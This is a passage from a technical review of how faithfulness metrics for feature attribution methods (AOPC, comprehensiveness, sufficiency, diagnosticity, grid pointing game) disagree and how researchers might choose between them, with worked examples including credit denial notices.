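Gradient led by about 7 points with 10% of the words kept, and attention led by about 25 points with half kept. On French texts with another model, LFM2, attention led at 10%, gradient at 20% and 30%, and attention again at 40% and 50%.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found a similar effect on agreement between methods. They compared six attribution methods on one DistilBERT model trained on e-SNLI. To measure agreement, they calculated the share of methods that selected each token, then averaged over all tokens that at least one method selected. The score for two methods therefore ranges from 0.5, when they have no tokens in common, to 1, when their selections are identical. When every method selected the same fixed number of tokens, LIME, a version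 of SHAP and the plain gradient did best on most comparisons with other methods and with human annotations.

Kamp and colleagues then let the number of selected tokens vary with the method and the sentence. They selected each token that scored higher than both its neighbours and above the sentence average. This rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while the human annotators had marked about 4. It mainly helped Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and the other methods lost their advantage.

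Part of this improvement may come from selecting more tokens. Inputs in this data set average 21 tokens, and two random selections from an input of that length have an expected agreement of about 0.56 if each contains four tokens and 0.66 if each contains ten. The improvement also disappeared when Kamp and colleagues compared the new rule with fixed selections of more than five tokens. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that selecting too many tokens artificially raises agreement and that selecting too few leaves out important ones.

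Reporting results over a range of selection sizes shows whether a ranking depends on the cut-off, and random selections of the same sizes show how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Signed and unsigned scores

Some methods report whether a feature counts for or against the prediction, and others report only how much it matters. The deletion test favours methods that report signs. Suppose three features contribute 4, −3 and 2 to an output of 3. Removing them in order of signed score (4, 2, −3) gives outputs of −1, −3 and 0. Removing them in order of size alone (4, −3, 2) gives −1, 2 and 0. Including the starting value, the average height of the deletion curve is −0.25 with signs and 1.00 without them. Lower is better, so the unsigned attribution scores worse even though it gives the correct size of every contribution.

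Tests that look for a planted cue can favour unsigned scores over signed ones. If the model uses the cue as evidence against the class, the cue gets a large negative score, which puts it at the bottom of a signed ranking but at the top of a ranking by absolute value.

A researcher can drop the signs from every method's scores before comparing them, but cannot add signs to scores that never had them. If a method has both signed and unsigned forms, testing each separately shows how much the sign matters. Soft-NS and Soft-NC need scores between 0 and 1, and the rule for converting scores to that range calls for the same caution. Setting negative scores to zero will keep different words than taking their absolute values.

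### Coarse maps and deeper layers

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) examines a test in which the methods compared differ in resolution and depth as well as sign. In this test, the grid pointing game, the researcher joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and computes an attribution map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so a uniform map scores 0.25.

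GradCAM did well on this test, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. But GradCAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final part of the network. The other two methods trace the output back to the pixels, which is harder. When Rao and colleagues applied all three to the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18, the differences largely disappeared. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a longer version of the study, repeats this finding.

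Maps from the last layer are also much coarser, and researchers have to enlarge them to image size. Comparing methods on the same layer therefore equalises both depth and resolution. To change resolution alone, Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps. On VGG11, blurred Integrated Gradients maps scored higher than GradCAM, even though they still explained the full network. Coarseness alone can therefore account for GradCAM's lead on that network.

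Blurring helps partly because the test ignores negative scores. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the correct photograph have scores of 4 and −2, and two in another photograph have scores of 3 and −3. Counting only the positive scores gives the correct photograph $4/(4+3) = 0.57$. Averaging each pair first gives scores of 1 and 1 in the correct photograph and 0 and 0 in the other, so the result is 1. Averaging doesn't change the total score in either photograph, but without it the test discards the negative scores.

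Blurring gradient times input improved the results on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it scrambles the signs of the contributions. ResNet18 uses it to centre the values passing between layers around zero. When they added it to VGG11, blurring no longer improved the results.

A second version of the grid gives the opposite ranking. Rao and colleagues processed each photograph separately, so that the other three could not affect the score for its class. They also used the same class in two of the corners. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly, while GradCAM also highlighted the second photograph of the class, which had no influence on the output. The near-perfect scores partly follow from the design, since the gradient is exactly zero wherever the network has no connection. But GradCAM made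 a real error, which the ordinary grid would not have revealed.

A fair comparison would apply all methods to the same layer, reduce their maps to the same resolution and include a blurred random map as a control. Someone who wants to know which pixels the whole network used still needs results for the input layer.

### Raw AOPC across models

Researchers also use AOPC to compare models, for instance to claim that a new training procedure makes explanations more faithful. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies at leading venues that do so. They show that such comparisons favour models that rely on few features, with the example of two linear models whose four features all equal 1:

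| Model | Contributions, largest first | Drops after each removal | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both attributions are exactly right, but the second model scores higher because a single feature provides most of its output. An older normalisation, which Zhao and Aletras use, divides the score by the change in output when the whole input is blank. This does not remove the difference here, because that change is 1 for both models.

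Edin and colleagues instead find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of removal can achieve for a given model and input, and rescale the result:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

Both linear models then score 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The eleven studies include the work by Hase and colleagues on BERT models trained with missing words. They reported a large fall on BoolQ in the best comprehensiveness score a search could find, which describes the attainable range and not the quality of any attribution method.

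Normalising the comprehensiveness scores changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the orders before and after was 0.71 to 0.93 on four data sets, but only 0.25 on AG News. The order of the attribution methods within a model changed less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Normalisation cannot change the order of the methods on a single input, because they all share the same limits. It can change their order when scores are averaged over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range.

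Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with the beam search that Zhou and Shah used. Keeping five partial rankings at each step was enough on most data sets, but AG News required 1,000. With five, the search took about a minute for a 100-word text on BERT.

Normalisation does not make all models comparable, because a ranking cannot always express how features work together. Edin and colleagues define a model that outputs $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$. When all four features are 1, its AOPC can range from 0.65 to 0.925. The Shapley values are 0.35 for each of the first two features and 0.15 for each of the other two, so a deletion test removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. But removing $x_1$ eliminates the first term, so removing $x_2$ next does not change the output. The AOPC is 0.85 and the normalised score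 is 0.73. If OR replaces AND in both terms, the same Shapley values get a normalised score of 1. The second model's explanation would therefore appear more faithful, although both explanations are correct Shapley values.

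## Choosing between metrics that disagree

Two accepted metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when the rationales have the same size and the model is fully known. Take the model

$$s = 0.6\,(a \text{ OR } b) + 0.4\,c$$

with all three features present, which gives an output of 1.

| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with nothing else | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
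|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.4** |
| $\{c\}$ | 0.6 | **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0** |

Of the single features, $\{c\}$ scores better on comprehensiveness and $\{a\}$ scores better on sufficiency. The ranking of the two pairs also reverses between the metrics. Every figure in the table is correct. Removing $a$ changes nothing because $b$ compensates, but keeping only $a$ preserves more of the output than keeping only $c$. A better removal operator would not resolve the disagreement, because the formula defines the output for every combination of features.

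Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict on a single input. Their model has four features, and adding a feature never lowers its output, so the conflict does not depend on features that count against the prediction. The table shows their three attributions, rescaled so that the output with all features is 1. The rationale is always the two highest-scoring features.

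| Attribution scores | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each attribution ranks first on one metric. The first row contains the leave-one-out scores, which have zero infidelity by definition but rank last on the other two metrics.

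### Testing the metrics for consistency

When metrics disagree, researchers might try to find out which ones are good. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed two ideas from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. They checked only reliability, because checking validity would require the true attribution scores.

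They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers. They used an edge detector as a control. For the first two metrics, they computed AOPC while replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting from the top of the ranking for one and the bottom for the other. For the third, they changed one pixel at a time and correlated the pixels' scores with the changes in output.

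When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. When the lowest-scoring pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient times input scored worst. A metric that ranks an edge detector first measures faithfulness poorly. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge-like maps rank large areas of uniform colour lowest, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

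To measure consistency, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the judges and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the highest-scoring pixels removed first. Leaving out the edge detector reduced it to 0.37, and switching to random colours as well reduced it to 0.13. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, but they were poor predictors of which method would do best on the next image.

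However, a low alpha does not prove that a metric is wrong. Psychological raters usually judge the same people, whereas each image here is a different case. If one method describes the network better on photographs of ships and another on photographs of frogs, even a perfect metric would rank the two methods differently from image to image.

Another of their checks can give a useless metric a high score. Tomsett and colleagues treated a metric as more reliable if its scores for different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image. For AOPC with the highest-scoring pixels removed first, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67. But a metric that ignored the attributions and measured only how easily an image's prediction breaks down would get a correlation of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses adapted versions of both checks, and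 notes that a reliable test is not necessarily valid.

For each attribution method, AOPC values from the two removal orders correlated positively across images, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.77. High values are good in one order and low values in the other, so if Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw values, a method tended to do well in one order on the images where it did badly in the other. Differences in how easily predictions break down may also explain this odd result.

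They used one network and one data set, and present the results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general conclusion.

### Telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

Chan, Kong and Liang tried to get closer to validity in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. If $m$ is the metric and higher values are better, this is

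$$D(m) = P\big(m(u) > m(v)\ \big|\ u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big).$$

To obtain such pairs, they take $u$ from an attribution method and use random scores for $v$.

Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to support their soft metrics. On average, soft comprehensiveness scored 0.529, against 0.394 for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency scored 0.462, against 0.349. The soft version scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons. But a metric that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5, so only soft comprehensiveness did better than chance, and only slightly. Ties may explain some of the low values, because the definition counts a tie as a failure. Huang and Chan's later results suggest that the size of the random scores could also have influenced the soft metrics.

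Diagnosticity rests on the assumption that attribution methods are more faithful than random scores, which is one of the things researchers use metrics to test. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, three well-known methods did no better than a random ranking. If an attribution is less faithful than random scores, a metric that correctly rates it lower gets a lower diagnosticity score. Distinguishing attributions from random scores is also easier than choosing between two serious methods. Zhao and Aletras found that their metrics still ranked the attribution methods differently.

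Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, apply diagnosticity to the explanations that a language model writes for its answers. Random text would not work as a comparison, so they edit the model's stored facts in two different ways. One edited model treats Rihanna as a researcher, and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. For the first model, a good metric should score this explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer".

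One study tested seven metrics on four tasks with two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. No metric's diagnosticity was significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. The most dependable metric, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five. CC-SHAP compares the Shapley-based scores for the answer with those for the explanation. When it was applied to reasoning written before the answer, its diagnosticity on an analogy task was 0.318 with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma.

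Metrics with only two possible values scored close to zero, but they may have given both explanations the same value rather than favoured the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava replaced some of these metrics with continuous versions and concluded that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. One metric cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes. Its diagnosticity on the analogy task rose from 0.014 to 0.501, which is what breaking the ties at random would achieve. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots. Its diagnosticity on a fact-checking task rose from 0.008 to 0.824, which is too large an increase for random tie-breaking to explain.

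The results also depend on whether the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable for the edited model than the other one. The share was close to 100% on the fact-checking task but below 50% on the analogy task, so many of the analogy labels may be wrong. Even the high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit in the main experiments just stated the new fact in the prompt, and a sentence is usually more predictable for a language model if it repeats the prompt.

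### Where the checking stops

Like the reliability scores for randomisation tests described earlier, MetaQuantus (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics with slight and severe disturbances of the input or the network. A metric counts as reliable if its scores stay steady under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. The model's confidence tends to follow the same pattern, so a metric that mostly reflected confidence could look reliable without measuring faithfulness.

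All these checks need a substitute for the true scores:

| Check | What it takes as true |
|---|---|
| Agreement between images | The same attribution methods are best on most images |
| Diagnosticity with random scores | Attribution methods are more faithful than random scores |
| Diagnosticity with edited models | The edit changed the reasons for the model's answer |
| MetaQuantus | The correct result survives slight disturbances but not severe ones |

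Checking these assumptions would require further tests with assumptions of their own. Researchers can avoid this by building a model whose workings they know, but that validates the metric only on that model. Tomsett and colleagues tried this with artificial images. They could obtain true maps only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble those on more complex models.

Researchers can still use the checks to rule out metrics. If an edge detector gets the best score, something is wrong with the metric or how the researcher applied it, and the researcher can see this without knowing the true scores. But the checks don't help the researcher choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the opening example, where the model is already fully known. The researcher still has to decide which property of the model the explanation should describe.

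### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues treat such decisions as part of the definition of a metric. A researcher has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what to count in the explanation's favour in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They write this as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$ for the explanation $e$, $\ell$ is the assessment of each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of them are:

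| Metric | Comparison input | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | A large fall in the output | Single value |
| AOPC | Top $k$ features removed, for several $k$ | A large fall in the output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A high output | Single value |
| Insertion | Only the top $k$ features restored, for several $k$ | A high output | Mean |
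| Infidelity | Random perturbation | A small error in the predicted change | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it retrains the model.

Metrics might disagree because researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, because they share a concept that leaves details open, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They reject measurement error as the cause because comprehensiveness and sufficiency define different quantities, which would disagree even if measured perfectly. They reject rival concepts because all the metrics share one standard of accuracy, which is to compare a claim about the model with the model's outputs. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate but doesn't specify what the claim is, so it has to be chosen according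 to the explanation's intended use.

Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts is less convincing, because they admit only metrics that judge explanations by the model's outputs. Suppose one model checks a review for "tedious" and looks for "dull" only if "tedious" is missing, while another model checks for the two words in the opposite order. The two models give the same output for every input, so no metric in the scheme can distinguish them. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation should describe the model's internal steps would want a different explanation for each model when a review contains both words. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view as an example of a rival concept, but they include no metric based on it.

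### The reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that creditors in the United States must send to rejected applicants. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered, and the notice must include every principal reason. The rules do not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

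Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed such a method in 2022. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to ranking notices of equal length by the average share of the factors each one names. They then ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies the choices behind that ranking.

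The choice of reference profile can change which feature is the main reason. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use and by 1 for each late payment. An applicant uses 80% of the limit and has made two late payments. Compared with a strong applicant who uses 20% and has always paid on time, credit use contributes 3 and late payments contribute 2. Compared with a barely approved applicant who uses 70% and has also always paid on time, credit use contributes 0.5 and late payments contribute 2.

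Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the creditor denied the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure permits such a reference, but their example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

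The purpose of the notice gives less guidance when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
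| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gives two reasons based on the Shapley values lists late payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone gives two factors a score of zero if either is enough to trigger a penalty, as leave-one-out does on OR. In the table, it would list credit history and credit use, but correcting both improves the log-odds by only 4, the same as correcting one. Correcting late payments and credit use would improve them by 7, the most of any pair in the table, but neither ranking selects that pair.

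Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule for interactions. Such a rule could aim to avoid counting a joint effect twice, by dividing it among the features, or to show applicants which corrections matter, but the regulations do not specify which aim should decide the order of the reasons. They also leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work. Their analysis therefore narrows the choice of reference profile but does not produce a metric that an auditor could apply.

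### What a user can infer from the scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, also start from the use, but they ask whether a user can answer a specific question from the scores at all. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Their main theorem has four conditions:

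- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- **Distant reference:** some of the reference inputs have values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about.
- **Rich model class:** the model could behave in any of the ways under consideration within that range and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere.

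Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two conditions, and sufficiently large neural networks with ReLU units satisfy the last.

The user has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when it is true. Both refer to the least favourable model. The theorem says that

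$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which is what a coin flip achieves.

Two models with a single feature show why. Let the input be $x=1$ and the reference input 0. The first model is $f(x)=0.5x$. The second is $f(x)=x$ up to $x=0.75$ and $f(x)=1.5-x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the reference and 0.5 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 0.5 in both. But around $x=1$, the output rises with $x$ in the first model and falls in the second, so the user cannot tell from the positive score in which direction to change the feature. With several features, the proof uses linearity to apply the same argument to one feature at a time.

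The theorem does not cover the gradient because the gradient is not complete. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 for the first model and −1 for the second, so it answers the question correctly for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always answer such questions if the range is small enough, but they accept that it can fail over larger ranges.

The result is also about the worst case. For a family of simple polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. That error rate is high, but the sign is still right more often than a coin flip would be.

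The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both of which satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey misstate it when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about highly complex models, although the example above needs only two straight lines. The paper's own impossibility result concerns correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features rather than individual ones.

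*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next, so it cannot be stable. This matters to someone who wants one ranking for all such models, but not to an auditor examining a single deployed model.

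Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect or identified unusually large effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. On some of the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance, but no method did on images. The image results may be weak evidence about larger features, because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel slightly usually has little effect on a classifier.

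Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task and then running the model to answer the question. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 unit per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Such an effect must be visible over at least a fifth of that range, so 11 random trials have a more than 90% chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. They calculate that checking ten pixels in this way takes about 20,000 runs.

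### Four responses to the disagreement

Ju and colleagues want researchers to stop competing for better scores on unreliable metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who found that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks. But developers still have to choose an attribution method, and without any metrics they would probably choose the one whose maps look most plausible. Abandoning perturbation tests would also discard the evidence that some methods do no better than random scores.

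Other researchers try to improve the metrics, for example by normalising AOPC or hiding the shape of the mask. Tomsett and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a metric compare it with earlier ones, test variants of it and look for ways to exploit it. This work removes errors, and researchers who have already decided what to measure need it. But it cannot settle the choice between $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ in the opening example, because neither metric contains an error.

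Reporting more results is an easier response. Basu and Chakraborty report two removal operators, Tomsett and colleagues recommend several metrics, and Sarpong and Commey want every paper to state its reference input, its perturbations and its definition of an absent feature. Readers can then see how much a ranking depends on these choices, but they get no rule for choosing when the results differ. Combining the results doesn't provide a rule either, because the winner can depend on the weights. If a researcher adds comprehensiveness to one minus sufficiency, $\{c\}$ wins by 0.8 to 0.6, but $\{a\}$ wins by 1.8 to 1.6 if the sufficiency term counts three times as much.

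Choosing the metric by its use resolves this example. Comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know how much the prediction would weaken without a feature, and sufficiency suits someone who wants a short extract that supports the prediction by itself. But the credit case shows that important choices can remain open even when the use is regulated, and the lender who makes them may prefer reasons that are hard to contest. A regulator could limit this freedom by fixing the metric before anyone sees the results.

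Defining the use precisely may also show that the attribution is unnecessary. If an applicant asks whether using less credit would have led to approval, the lender can change that input and run the model again. Attribution is more valuable when nobody knows which question to ask, as when a developer is searching for an unknown shortcut in the model, but then the intended use gives the least guidance about which metric to choose.
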